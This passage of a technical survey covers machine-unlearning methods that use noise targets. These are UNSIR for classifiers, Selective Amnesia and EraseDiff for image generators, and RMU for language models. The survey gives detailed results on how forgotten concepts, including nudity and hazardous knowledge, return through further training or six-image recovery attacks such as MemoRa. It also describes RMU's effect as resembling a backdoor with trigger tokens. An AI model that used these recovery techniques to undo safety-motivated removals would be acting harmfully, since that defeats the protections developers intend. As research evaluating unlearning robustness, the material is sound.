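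One training step with n labelled "airplane" changes w by

η(1 − σ(w·n))n,

where η is the learning rate. Because n points away from real airplanes, moving w toward n lowers their score. With η = 1, the real airplane's score falls from 2 to 1.12, then to 0.37 and then to −0.22, although the classifier has trained on no airplane images. With η = 0.1, the score is still 1.74 after three steps.

Random noise mostly points in directions unrelated to airplanes. If the noise has length 1 and d entries, the average change in w is about −ηw/(4d). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, so if w has length 2, the airplane's score would at first fall about 5,400 times more slowly with random noise than with optimised noise of the same length.

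In a deep network such as a ResNet, the activations entering the last layer are never negative, so the noise's activations can't point away from those of airplanes. Training the last layer on the noise would, by itself, raise the airplane score of any image whose activations overlap with those of the noise. The forgetting must come from changes in earlier layers or from training on the retained images, which teaches the network not to classify ordinary photographs as airplanes.

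The method seems to depend heavily on the retained images. Tarun and colleagues normally mix 20 copies of a batch of 256 noise images with 1,000 images from each retained class. When they used only 50 images per class, accuracy after the impair step was 43.43% on airplanes, the class to be forgotten, and 13.95% on the other classes. The network may have started to label many images as airplanes regardless of what they showed.

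Tarun and colleagues also tried the opposite kind of noise, optimised to minimise the network's error. It caused some forgetting but gave worse results overall. In the linear classifier, such noise would slightly strengthen the class, so the forgetting they observed must have had another cause, perhaps the training on retained images.

### One class through impair and repair

The main experiment aimed to make a ResNet-18 forget class 0 of CIFAR-10, the airplane class. The impair step ran for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.02, and the repair step ran for one epoch at 0.01. The table tracks one run and includes the retrained reference for comparison.

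| Stage | Accuracy on the other nine classes (%) | Accuracy on airplanes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 77.86 | 81.01 |
| After impair | 63.75 | 0.50 |
| After repair | 71.31 | 0.00 |
| Retrained reference | 78.32 | 0.00 |

The impair step reduced accuracy on airplanes to almost zero, but it also lowered accuracy on the other classes by 14 percentage points. The repair step recovered just over half of the accuracy lost on the other classes. Over three runs, final accuracy on those classes averaged 71.06%, about 7 points below the reference.

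The whole procedure took less than 4 seconds, including 1.1 seconds to optimise the noise in 40 steps. A method that instead adds noise to the weights took more than two hours on the same task and left accuracy on the other classes at 10.85%.

### What the learning rate contributes

With a batch size of 256, the impair epoch has only about 55 training steps, so each step has to be large. Tarun and colleagues varied the learning rate for the impair epoch while keeping the repair rate at 0.01. Each cell gives accuracy on the other classes, then on airplanes.

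| Impair learning rate | After impair (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.38 / 0.00 | 37.86 / 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 24.17 / 1.70 | 41.07 / 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 68.28 / 1.10 | 71.47 / 0.00 |
| 0.001 | 77.75 / 72.06 | 69.45 / 0.80 |

At the two highest rates, the impair step ruined the network, and one epoch of repair did not restore it. At the lowest rate, the impair step changed little, but the repair step then reduced accuracy on airplanes from 72.06% to 0.80% and lowered accuracy on the other classes by 8 points. Repair can therefore cause forgetting as well as undo damage, because it trains the network only on the other nine classes.

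Training on retained images doesn't always have such a strong effect. In the main comparison, further training on them without an impair step left accuracy on airplanes at 24.55%. Even a weak impair step may make the class easier to remove, or the two experiments' settings may explain the difference.

The repair step also involves a trade-off. In AllCNN, a smaller image classifier, reducing the repair rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised final accuracy on the other classes from 73.62% to 80.90%, but left 0.3% accuracy on airplanes instead of zero. In ResNet-18, a repair rate of 0.1 cut accuracy on the other classes to 30.85%.

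### Relearning times

Deleting the airplane output unit would also reduce accuracy on airplanes to zero, so accuracy alone can't show whether UNSIR does more than that. To estimate how much information remained, Tarun and colleagues counted how many epochs each network needed to relearn the forgotten class to its original accuracy when trained on 500 random images from the full dataset per epoch. These are the results for ResNet-18 and airplanes.

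| Method | Other classes (%) | Airplanes (%) | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 78.32 | 0.00 | 77 |
| UNSIR | 71.06 | 0.00 | 90 |
| Gradient ascent on airplanes | 66.67 | 7.44 | 54 |
| Further training on other classes | 78.11 | 24.55 | 8 |

Tarun and colleagues treat a longer relearning time as a sign of more robust erasure. By this measure, UNSIR did much better than further training, after which the network relearned airplanes in eight epochs. The UNSIR network also took longer to relearn them than the reference did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that UNSIR removed more. The network was worse at the other nine classes too, and general damage could slow the learning of any class. In the linear version of Thaler's module, training on an inverted target likewise slowed relearning while leaving the whole pattern in the weights.

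The results for AllCNN are less favourable. After forgetting two classes, the network relearned them in 74 epochs, while the retrained reference needed more than 100. This suggests that some of the association was hidden rather than removed, but one pair of times is weak evidence without knowing how much relearning times vary among retrained networks. When AllCNN forgot only airplanes, both networks needed more than 100 epochs, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

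A forgotten class can also be relearned from labelled noise, without real images. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, feed random vectors into a network's last layer and select those that it assigns to a retained class with low confidence. They label these vectors as the forgotten class and retrain only the last layer, adding high-confidence vectors to protect the retained classes. In models that had forgotten a class through several other methods, this substantially restored recognition of real images from that class. According to their analysis, a training step helps recovery if the average noise vector points in a direction close enough to that of the real images' average activations.

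Tarun and colleagues also measured the Euclidean distance between the networks' weights. The UNSIR network was 164 from the original ResNet-18, the retrained network was 82 from it, and the two were 185 from each other. Tarun and colleagues argue that many different sets of weights could count as having forgotten a class, so a network need not resemble the reference. Distance between weights is also a poor guide to behaviour. In *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a comparison of 23 methods, two methods ended at the same distance from the reference, but one kept the network's accuracy on retained data and the other damaged it.

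### Larger deletions and other networks

UNSIR can remove several classes at once. The owner optimises separate noise for each class but runs impair and repair only once. When UNSIR removed seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from ResNet-18, accuracy on the remaining three rose from 79.36% to 82.86%. Tarun and colleagues observe that repair becomes more effective as the number of forgotten classes grows. However, telling three classes apart is easier than telling ten apart, and the retrained reference reached 91.39%, which is 8.5 points higher. This gap is slightly larger than when the network forgot only airplanes.

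The gap was smaller on CIFAR-100, where the networks had first trained on the large ImageNet dataset. After ResNet-18 forgot one class, its accuracy on the other 99 was 75.36%, compared with 78.37% for the reference. Both had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. However, the impair step used a learning rate of 0.01 for the last layer and only 0.0001 for the other layers. This favours changes in the last layer, so UNSIR may only have hidden the class. The CIFAR-100 results do not include relearning times, which could help detect this.

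Faces were harder to remove. On a set of 100 people, ResNet-18 still recognised 3% of the images of one forgotten person. A vision transformer made to forget 20 people still recognised 26% of their images, down from 91.3%. Its accuracy on the other 80 people fell from 91.52% to 85.21%.

### An independent test in 2025

Li and colleagues tried to make a ResNet-18 forget the airplanes in CIFAR-10, applying each method with the settings from its original publication. UNSIR largely failed. The network still classified 70.46% of the airplanes correctly, while a retrained network classified none correctly. UNSIR kept accuracy on the retained training images at 100% and took 0.8% of the time needed for retraining.

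The starting network may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 was 93.24% accurate on test data, while Tarun and colleagues' network was only about 78% accurate. A learning rate that damages a weaker network may be too low to damage a better-trained one. The high accuracy on both airplanes and the other classes resembles what Tarun and colleagues saw after an impair step at a learning rate of 0.001, but in their experiment the repair step then removed the class.

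The network's confidence had changed more than its predictions. A membership attack based on confidence classified 88.42% of the airplane images as never used in training, but an attack based on whether the predictions were correct classified only 29.54% that way. An owner who relied on the first attack would have concluded that the deletion had mostly worked.

In the same test, accuracy on airplanes was 1.5% with the untrained teacher and 3.48% with SalUn. Both methods trained on the airplane images, which UNSIR did not have. GKT, the only method in the comparison besides UNSIR designed solely to remove whole classes, reduced accuracy on airplanes to zero by ruining the network, which was left with 11.08% accuracy on the retained images.

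### Where the method applies

UNSIR can remove only whole classes. The objective for the noise contains the class label but no information about any particular image, so the noise can't single out one photograph of an airplane. UNSIR can remove a person from a face recognition network if each person is a separate class.

UNSIR also depends on retained data. With 50 images per retained class, accuracy on those classes after repair was 34.81%. It rose to 64.45% with 500 images per class and 74.03% with 3,000. The last figure is still below the reference, even though 3,000 images per class is 60% of the retained data. An owner who has kept little or none of the training data therefore can't use UNSIR without seriously reducing accuracy on the retained classes.

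Tarun and colleagues report only the average accuracy on the retained classes, which could hide severe damage to classes that resemble the forgotten one. When airplanes are forgotten, the average shortfall of about 7 points could mean that all nine other classes lost 7 points each, or that one lost 65 and the rest lost nothing. Uneven damage is plausible because Dolgova and Stich found that other forgetting methods did the most harm to the digits most similar to the forgotten one. In CIFAR-10, birds and ships would be worth checking because, like airplanes, they often appear against sky or water.

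## Image generators trained to reconstruct noise

A classifier's corrupted target can only be a wrong label or a set of wrong probabilities. An image generator outputs a picture, so its corrupted target can also be a picture, and the simplest choice is noise. Several methods for generators train the network to output noise, whereas UNSIR feeds noise into a classifier.

*Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) studies generators that randomly sample an image to match a label or text prompt. To make such a generator forget a concept, the trainer chooses a substitute, such as images with random pixel values, and trains the generator to produce it in response to prompts for that concept.

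### The three parts of the objective

Let p(x|θ, c) be the probability that a generator with weights θ draws the image x for the prompt c. Selective Amnesia maximises

L(θ) = E_q[log p(x|θ, c_f)] − (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)² + E_r[log p(x|θ, c_r)],

where c_f is a prompt for the forgotten concept and c_r a prompt for a retained one. E_q is an average over substitute images and E_r an average over images of retained concepts.

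The first term trains the generator to draw the substitute when prompted for the forgotten concept. The second is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation, which keeps important weights near their original values θᵢ\*. The third replays images that the generator drew before the forgetting began. The importance values Fᵢ are also computed from generated images, so the trainer needs none of the original training data.

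In Heng and Soh's formula, those images cover all concepts, including the forgotten one, so a strong penalty also preserves some of what the trainer wants the model to forget.

### Why the method raises a likelihood instead of lowering one

A more direct objective would lower the log-likelihood of the concept's own images. The two kinds of generator that Heng and Soh studied, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, can't calculate this exactly, so they train on a lower bound, a number that the true log-likelihood never falls below. Raising the bound for an image from −100 to −90 guarantees that the true value is at least −90, but lowering it from −100 to −200 could leave the true value at −95. When Heng and Soh tried to make a generator of handwritten digits forget zeros by lowering the bound, it kept drawing them, and its other digits got much worse.

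Raising the likelihood of a substitute avoids the problem. The probabilities of all possible images add up to 1, so any probability the substitute gains must come from other images. Heng and Soh prove that if the original generator matches the concept's distribution p exactly and the new one matches the substitute's distribution q exactly, the average log-likelihood of the concept's images falls by KL(p‖q), which is positive whenever p and q differ.

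For example, suppose only four images are possible, and the original generator draws two of them, both airplanes, with probability ½ each. If it learns to draw all four equally often, the average log-likelihood of the airplanes falls by log 2, or 0.69. If it instead learns to substitute the other two images, drawing each of them with probability 0.49 and each airplane with probability 0.01, the average falls by log 50, or 3.9.

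Heng and Soh recommend uniform noise as the substitute because it is far from the distribution of natural images. By their formula, however, a realistic substitute that avoids the concept can lower the concept's likelihood even further, since uniform noise gives every possible image the same small probability, including images of the concept. This makes little practical difference with real images, because uniform noise would almost never produce an airplane by chance. The proof also assumes that the generator trains only on the substitute, without the penalty or replay.

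### Digits and airplanes replaced by noise

Heng and Soh tested uniform noise on three generators, each with ten classes. They then used a separate classifier to label the images generated for the forgotten class. If these images contain no information about the class, the classifier should give each class a probability of about 10%, and the entropy of its output, which measures uncertainty, should approach 2.30. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

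| Forgotten class | Probability of that class, before / after (%) | Entropy after | FID on other classes, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 (MNIST) | 96.7 / 5.8 | 2.19 | not measured |
| Airplane (CIFAR-10) | 97.9 / 15.6 | 1.47 | 9.67 / 9.08 |
| Airplane (STL-10) | 98.7 / 1.9 | 1.80 | 14.5 / 18.0 |

The small improvement in FID on CIFAR-10 came with a loss of variety, which Heng and Soh attribute to slight overfitting. Without replay, FID on CIFAR-10 worsened to 126, and the classifier still gave "airplane" a probability of 73.7%. Raising λ from 10 to 100 reduced the entropy from 1.47 to 1.07, as expected if the penalty also protects the forgotten class.

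### Noise in the image or in the prediction

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In training, the model receives a mixture

xₜ = √aₜ x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) ε,

where x₀ is a training image, ε is Gaussian noise and aₜ sets the proportions at step t. The model learns to predict ε. Selective Amnesia replaces x₀ with an image of uniform noise but keeps the correct ε as the target, so the model learns to denoise its way toward an image that is itself noise.

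*Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) changes the target instead. Its method, EraseDiff, keeps the image to be forgotten as x₀ but replaces ε. One version uses the model's own prediction for a different class, which steers the output toward a plausible substitute. Another uses uniform random noise unrelated to ε. If the trainer draws this noise afresh each time, the prediction drifts toward a flat grey. The model then subtracts grey instead of ε, so the noise stays in the picture.

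EraseDiff also adjusts each training step so that forgetting interferes as little as possible with training on the retained data. Wu and colleagues tested both targets by training a CIFAR-10 model to forget airplanes.

| | Probability of airplane (%) | FID on other classes | Variety (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97 | 9.63 | 0.79 |
| Another class as target | 24 | 8.66 | 0.77 |
| Noise as target | 22 | 7.61 | 0.72 |

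The two targets suppressed airplanes about equally. Noise gave the better FID but less variety. In the same comparison, Selective Amnesia had a probability of 6% and took 140 minutes, while EraseDiff took about 13 minutes.

### Celebrities replaced by strangers

Heng and Soh trained Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, to respond to "Brad Pitt" with images of a middle-aged man and to "Angelina Jolie" with images of a middle-aged woman. In images where a celebrity detector found a face, the average probability it gave to Pitt fell from 0.61 to 0.08, and for Jolie it fell from 0.74 to 0.08.

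The pictures still suited the prompts. Only 6% of the images for Pitt contained no face, compared with 35% for ESD, a method that steers the model away from a concept without specifying a substitute. Heng and Soh also trained the model to draw clowns in place of both actors, which shows how freely the trainer can choose the substitute.

Some of the change spread to other celebrities with similar features, which Heng and Soh call "concept leakage". Nudity was harder to remove than a person. Using clothed people as the substitute made the model draw much less nudity, but ESD suppressed it more. Most of the remaining cases came from prompts that didn't mention nudity directly but named artists or styles associated with it.

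### Image completion that ends in noise

Some generators complete a damaged picture instead of drawing one from a prompt. They resemble the autoassociative networks in earlier sections. In *Machine Unlearning for Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) count an image as forgotten when the model can no longer reconstruct it faithfully from partial information.

Their models have an encoder E, which turns the incomplete image into a list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a complete image. Only the encoder trains. If E₀ is the original encoder and T the operation that removes part of an image, the loss is the average of

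‖E(T(x_r)) − E₀(T(x_r))‖ + α‖E(T(x_f)) − E₀(T(n))‖,

where x_r is a retain image, x_f a forget image and n an image of Gaussian noise. The first term keeps the codes of retain images where they were. The second moves the codes of forget images toward the code that the original encoder gives to noise, so the unchanged decoder produces something close to noise. The standard value of α is 0.25.

### The argument for Gaussian noise

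Li and colleagues derive this loss from information theory. Their initial goal is to make outputs on the forget set diverge as far as possible from the real images. The divergence has no upper limit, so training on it directly would be unstable. They therefore consider only outputs with the same mean and covariance as the real images, and state that a Gaussian distribution then gives the largest divergence.

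This can't be true in general, because if the real images were themselves Gaussian, their divergence from that Gaussian would be zero, the smallest value possible. But the Gaussian does have the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance. It therefore keeps none of the images' other regularities, such as edges and shapes, which is a sensible reason to choose it.

The second part of the argument connects the loss to mutual information, a measure of how much one random quantity reveals about another. The aim is to maximize the mutual information between completed retain images and the real ones, and between completed forget images and the noise. If two codes have length 1 and lie a distance d apart, their dot product is 1 − d²/2, so it increases as they get closer. Li and colleagues prove that smaller distances in the loss raise a lower bound on the mutual information.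 The proof assumes that the original model reconstructs images perfectly and that its encoder exactly reverses its decoder.

The guarantee is weak. If all the original codes in a batch of K images are at right angles and every distance in the loss is zero, the bound equals

log K − log(1 + (K − 1)/e),

which stays below 1, or about 1.4 bits, however large K is. A picture contains far more information than that. The argument for the forget set has a further difficulty if the trainer draws new noise at every step. The output for a forget image then can't reveal which noise image the trainer happened to draw, and the encoder can only move the code toward the middle of the noise codes. That may be enough to spoil the reconstruction, but it isn't what the theorem describes.

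### Image quality on both sets

Li and colleagues applied the method to a diffusion model trained on photographs of places and to two models trained on ImageNet, VQ-GAN and a masked autoencoder (MAE). The forget set contained 50 classes of places for the diffusion model and 100 ImageNet classes for the other two, and the retain set was the same size. Each model filled in a missing square of 128 × 128 pixels. The table gives values before and after forgetting. The similarity score uses a network called CLIP to compare the content of the completed and real images.

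| Model | Retain FID | Forget FID | Retain similarity | Forget similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 12.2 / 13.4 | 14.6 / 107.9 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| VQ-GAN | 14.4 / 15.0 | 14.4 / 83.4 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.60 |
| MAE | 56.7 / 59.9 | 84.1 / 153.0 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.67 |

Image quality collapsed on the forget set and barely changed on the retain set. A simpler method, which trained the model to output Gaussian noise for forget images, came close on VQ-GAN and MAE, with forget FIDs of 79.5 and 136.5. Its forget FID on the diffusion model was only 36.9, so working on the codes helped most there. When Li and colleagues replaced the retain images with images from unrelated classes, the diffusion model's FID was 17.9 on the retain set and 75.5 on the forget set. The method can therefore work without the original retain data, though it forgets and retains somewhat less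 well.

The model fails on the forget set by these numbers, but a model retrained without that set probably wouldn't fail so badly. An image-completion model that was not trained on a particular kind of room could probably still extend the room's walls and floor, just as Munawar and colleagues' ordinary autoencoder could reproduce digits it was not trained on.

The frozen decoder is another reason to doubt that the method removes what it targets. The decoder learned from the forget images and hasn't changed since, so it would still draw them if given their old codes. Anyone with a copy of the original encoder could supply those codes. Someone without it could search for a code that makes the decoder reproduce a given forget image, then compare the result with that of a decoder that never trained on that class. Judged against the retrained reference, the method probably hides much of what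 it targets.

### Concepts that return during unrelated training

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, tested whether forgotten concepts stay forgotten when someone trains the generator further for another purpose. They applied published unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion, then trained each model on ten other concepts, one after another, using 50 images and eight epochs for each. For a model that had forgotten golf balls, for example, the new concepts included golf clubs, frisbees and piano keyboards. A classifier removed any training image that contained a golf ball.

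Golf balls reappeared in generated images after they had been erased. A classifier recognised one in 54% of images with ESD and 46% with SalUn, up from 0% for both, compared with 98% for the original model. The share reached only 15% with MACE and 4% with Receler. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes the same kind of return, which it calls concept resurgence.

George and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia and other methods on people and nudity. The supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning* gives these shares of images in which the classifier recognised the concept.

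| Forgotten concept | Original model (%) | Selective Amnesia, before / after further training (%) | ESD, before / after further training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 6 / 33 | 3 / 54 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 34 / 61 | 8 / 52 |
| Nudity | 95 | 64 / 94 | 24 / 73 |

George and colleagues counted a concept as revived only if the classifier's accuracy reached 30% and the score for how well the images matched the prompts came within 0.02 of the original model's. With Selective Amnesia, nudity met both conditions after training on three concepts. The actors Pitt and Jolie did not, because their match scores remained too low, although the classifier recognised Jolie in most of her images. With ESD, nudity counted as revived after two concepts, Pitt after eight and Jolie after ten.

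George and colleagues followed the settings in each method's original paper, so for Selective Amnesia on Stable Diffusion they used ordinary men and women or clothed people as the substitutes. The results don't show how well the noise version would resist further training.

### Recovery from six images

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, tried to restore concepts that an image generator had been made to forget. Their procedure, MemoRa, takes six images of the concept and runs the model's generation process backwards to find noisy versions from which the model could produce them. It then blends pairs of these noisy versions and removes the noise to make 33 training images. With these, MemoRa trains a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the model, while the original weights stay fixed. The training runs for 500 steps and takes about 15 minutes.

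Recovery is the share of the lost performance that comes back:

(score after MemoRa − score after forgetting) / (original score − score after forgetting).

The last column gives the FID on ordinary prompts for each model after it had forgotten nudity and before recovery. The original model's FID was 17.

| Method | Nudity (%) | Parachute (%) | Church (%) | Garbage truck (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
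| ESD | 60 | 81 | 72 | 49 | 18 |
| SalUn | 8 | 85 | 62 | 51 | 34 |
| EraseDiff | 7 | 52 | 51 | 17 | 233 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 4 | 18 | 8 | 19 |
| Scissorhands | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 129 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, in which the prompt no longer leads to features that the model still has, from long-term forgetting, which changes the features themselves. The two models with the lowest recovery of nudity had also lost most of their ability to generate anything else. EraseDiff's FID improved to 59 during recovery because the adapter repaired some of the general damage. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder against prompts designed to bring the concept back, is more encouraging because it resisted recovery while keeping its FID close to the original.

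MemoRa's score doesn't separate recovery from new learning. Adapters of this kind can also teach an image generator new concepts, so six pictures of a parachute might be enough even for a model that had never been trained on one, and the comparison doesn't include such a model. One experiment suggests that old knowledge returned. Polowczyk and colleagues took a model that had forgotten nudity through ESD and trained the adapter only on images of nude men. Detections of exposed female breasts in 100 test images of women rose from 39 to 158, the same count as the original model's. This resembles Hinton and Plaut's finding that retraining on some associations revives others, although a model that can generate both clothed women and nude men might partly generalize to nude women without recovering old knowledge.

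None of the methods in the table appears to have used a noise target. SalUn pairs the concept with the wrong label. On Stable Diffusion, Wu and colleagues gave EraseDiff plausible targets: "a photo of pokemon" for nudity, and another class for objects. The EraseDiff model in the recovery experiment kept drawing clothed people, which also suggests a plausible target. *Scissorhands* (Wu and Harandi, 2024) applies noise to the weights instead, resetting those that matter most to the forget set to random values, and then repairs the model with training that avoids lowering the error on that set. Selective Amnesia was not part of the comparison.

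### Noise or a plausible substitute

Training a generator to output noise makes the removal more obvious than training it to output a substitute image. If it draws static for one name and normal portraits for every other name, users can tell which name the owner removed. A viewer can easily tell noise from a photograph, even though Li and colleagues argue that matching the mean and covariance of real images makes it hard to tell whether an output belongs to the forget set. A model retrained without pictures of Brad Pitt would probably draw some other man when given his name, which is much closer to Heng and Soh's substitute than to noise.

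Several later methods also aim for realistic outputs. According to *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026), *ReTrack* (2025) makes a model forget individual training images by redirecting the denoising process toward similar retained images. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses the distribution of images that the original model generates without regard to any particular concept. It identifies this as the closest distribution to the original that carries no information about the concept being removed, which keeps the change to the model as small as possible.

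Even with a plausible substitute, repetition could reveal the substitution, for example if "Brad Pitt" always produces the same type of middle-aged man, or a clown. The choice of substitute also affects neighbouring concepts, because similar names may pick up the name's new association.

The traces that noise targets and plausible targets leave inside the network are harder to compare. Neither kind of target contains the forgotten picture, unlike Thaler's complement, which preserves the whole pattern with its values inverted. But training on either can succeed by redirecting the prompt while leaving the ability to draw the concept intact. A noise target may make this easier, because one shared change that sends every forget image to the same place is enough, and a single later change could undo it. A plausible target could fail in the same way if the model treats "Brad Pitt" as another phrase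 for "a middle-aged man".

Among these experiments, only Wu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 compared the two targets directly, and both gave nearly the same probability of an airplane. The test measured only outputs. To find out which target removes more, someone would have to train two copies of the same generator, one toward noise and one toward a plausible substitute, then run MemoRa on both and on a model never trained on the concept.

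## Language models trained on random answers and random activations

The choice between noise and a plausible substitute also arises for language models. To make a model forget that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, a trainer can teach it plausible but wrong years, or disturb its hidden activations whenever it processes text about the subject. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested both methods on facts that a model had learned from ordinary text. Both lowered its accuracy on those facts, but further training on other facts restored most of the lost accuracy.

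### Random incorrect answers

The procedure starts from multiple-choice questions. For each wrong choice, the trainer writes a sentence that states it as a fact, and the model trains on these sentences in the ordinary way. For example, the choices for the year Juan Carlos became king are 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978. The correct answer is 1975, so the model trains on sentences that give the year as 1971, 1973 or 1978. It also trains on unrelated text, which protects the rest of its knowledge.

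Like a classifier trained on random wrong labels, the model learns to avoid the right answer. Anyone can then find that answer by asking the model to rank the four years and picking the one it ranks last.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal makes this problem precise. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights that hold it and U the forgetting procedure. The procedure removes the answer if

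I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information. In other words, the weights after forgetting must not depend on what the answer was. Random incorrect answers fail this condition when training runs to the end. If Juan Carlos had become king in 1973, the false sentences would have included 1975 and left out 1973, and the model would have learned to avoid a different year. Training on all four years equally often would remove this clue.

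A false sentence also repeats nearly everything in the true one, since only the year differs. Deeb and Roger therefore tried computing the loss on the year alone, but this made no significant difference.

### A random vector as the target

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove dangerous knowledge. It needs only text about the subject, not a list of questions and answers. The loss is

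L = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t of the forget text
  + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t of the retain text.

Here h(t) is the vector of activations that the model computes for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's vector for the same token and layer. The first term pushes the activations for forget text toward the vector c·u, and the second keeps the activations for other text close to those of the original model. For Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, Li and colleagues used layer 7 and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200.

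The vector u is the only noise in the method. The trainer draws its entries once, at random between 0 and 1, rescales u to length 1, and keeps it fixed, so the model learns one consistent wrong response to everything in the forget text. Because all the entries are positive, different draws of u point in broadly similar directions. Two such vectors with thousands of entries have a dot product of about 0.75, whereas vectors with entries centred on zero would be nearly at right angles.

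In a single weight matrix W, one training step on a token with input e changes the weights by

−η(We − c·u)eᵀ.

When c is large, this is close to ηc·ueᵀ. The changes for tokens e₁, e₂ and so on then add up to

ηc·u(e₁ + e₂ + …)ᵀ,

which is a single outer product linking the sum of the forget tokens to u. This resembles the shared shift that Palit and colleagues found in accidental forgetting, and it suggests why a change that reverses the response to some of the text could reverse it for the rest. The real method trains parts of three layers, so the match is only approximate.

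The length of the target vector matters more than its direction. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that this version worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction worked equally well at the same length. They suggest that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations.

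Normalisation is one possible explanation, as it was for Palit and colleagues' transformer. If the shared vector is 100 times as long as the token-specific part, the token-specific part is still present but makes up only about 1% of the next layer's input.

RMU changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, whereas UNDO, a later method, adds noise to weights throughout the network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, because RMU changes so few layers, it may obscure knowledge more than remove it.

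### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues also tested RMU on harmless school and university subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of four-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. They trained Zephyr-7B to forget one field at a time, using openly licensed textbooks as the forget text.

| Field to forget | Accuracy on it, before / after (%) | Accuracy on a related subject, before / after (%) | Accuracy on all of MMLU, before / after (%) |
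|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 / 27.0 | Mathematics: 34.6 / 29.2 | 58.6 / 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 / 27.8 | Jurisprudence: 71.3 / 37.0 | 58.6 / 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 / 27.3 | Econometrics: 45.6 / 41.2 | 58.6 / 55.0 |

Accuracy on each field fell almost to chance. Forgetting law also removed about three quarters of the model's above-chance accuracy on jurisprudence, although the overall score fell by only 4 points. The retain text was a general collection of Wikipedia articles, which did little to help the model separate law from jurisprudence. Li and colleagues had prepared retain texts closer to the forgotten subjects for their main experiments, but found that RMU worked better with clearly different text, which doesn't retrain the model on the forgotten subject.

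Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, found that a single token from the forget text can disrupt a model's answer when it appears in an ordinary question. They compare the effect to a backdoor, with the forget text as poisoned training data, its tokens as triggers, and the vector c·u as the triggered response.

Dang and colleagues' remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, preserves knowledge by adding small, independent Gaussian noise to the activations of each retain example during training. The model learns to tolerate small disturbances, roughly like those caused by stray forget tokens. Dang and colleagues measured the activation shifts these tokens cause and found them approximately Gaussian and centred near zero. The added noise made the models markedly steadier on ordinary questions without weakening the forgetting. This is consistent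 with An's 1996 analysis, which found that small input noise favours smoother functions.

Dang and colleagues also connect RMU to gradient ascent. If z is the activation vector for a forget example and v is small random noise with mean zero and variance μ in each entry, then

average of ℓ(z + v) ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) Tr(H),

where ℓ is the loss on the correct text, H is the matrix of its second derivatives and Tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries. The first-order effect of the noise averages to zero. If the loss curves upward, what remains is positive, so noise in the activations raises the loss just as gradient ascent does. The argument fits RMU only loosely, because RMU's vector is large, fixed and not centred on zero. In any case, a higher loss says nothing about whether the knowledge is gone, and Dang and colleagues themselves describe such methods as hiding it.

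### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger's test relies on an effect Hinton and Plaut found in 1987: retraining a network on some forgotten pairs revived the others. The tester splits a list of facts into two groups, T and V, and tries to make the model forget both. The tester then retrains the model on T and questions it about V. If a general tendency to answer wrongly was merely hiding V, retraining on T should weaken that tendency and bring V back. If the model has lost V, its accuracy on V should stay low.

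This works only if the facts are independent. Knowing that Pac-Man was released in 1980 doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king, so a model that relearns the first date and then produces the second must have had the second in its weights. Because the facts are independent, researchers can also retrain the model thoroughly on T without the risk of teaching it the answers to V.

Deeb and Roger used four collections of facts:

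- Years contains major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- The MMLU collection groups that benchmark's subjects into ten categories with little in common. Five supply the facts to be forgotten, and five serve as the retain set.
- A third collection covers hazardous subjects, with near-duplicate questions taken out.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning (additional training after its main training, or pretraining).

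Each collection had five parts of 157 facts, four for T and one for V. The main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The forgetting step used facts written as plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because forgetting should apply to a fact however someone phrases it.

Besides RMU and random incorrect answers, Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They retrained with six learning rates, each for up to six epochs, and reported the best result, averaged over two choices of V. The margin of error was at most about 5.5 percentage points.

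They measured the outcome by

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the forgetful model after retraining on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

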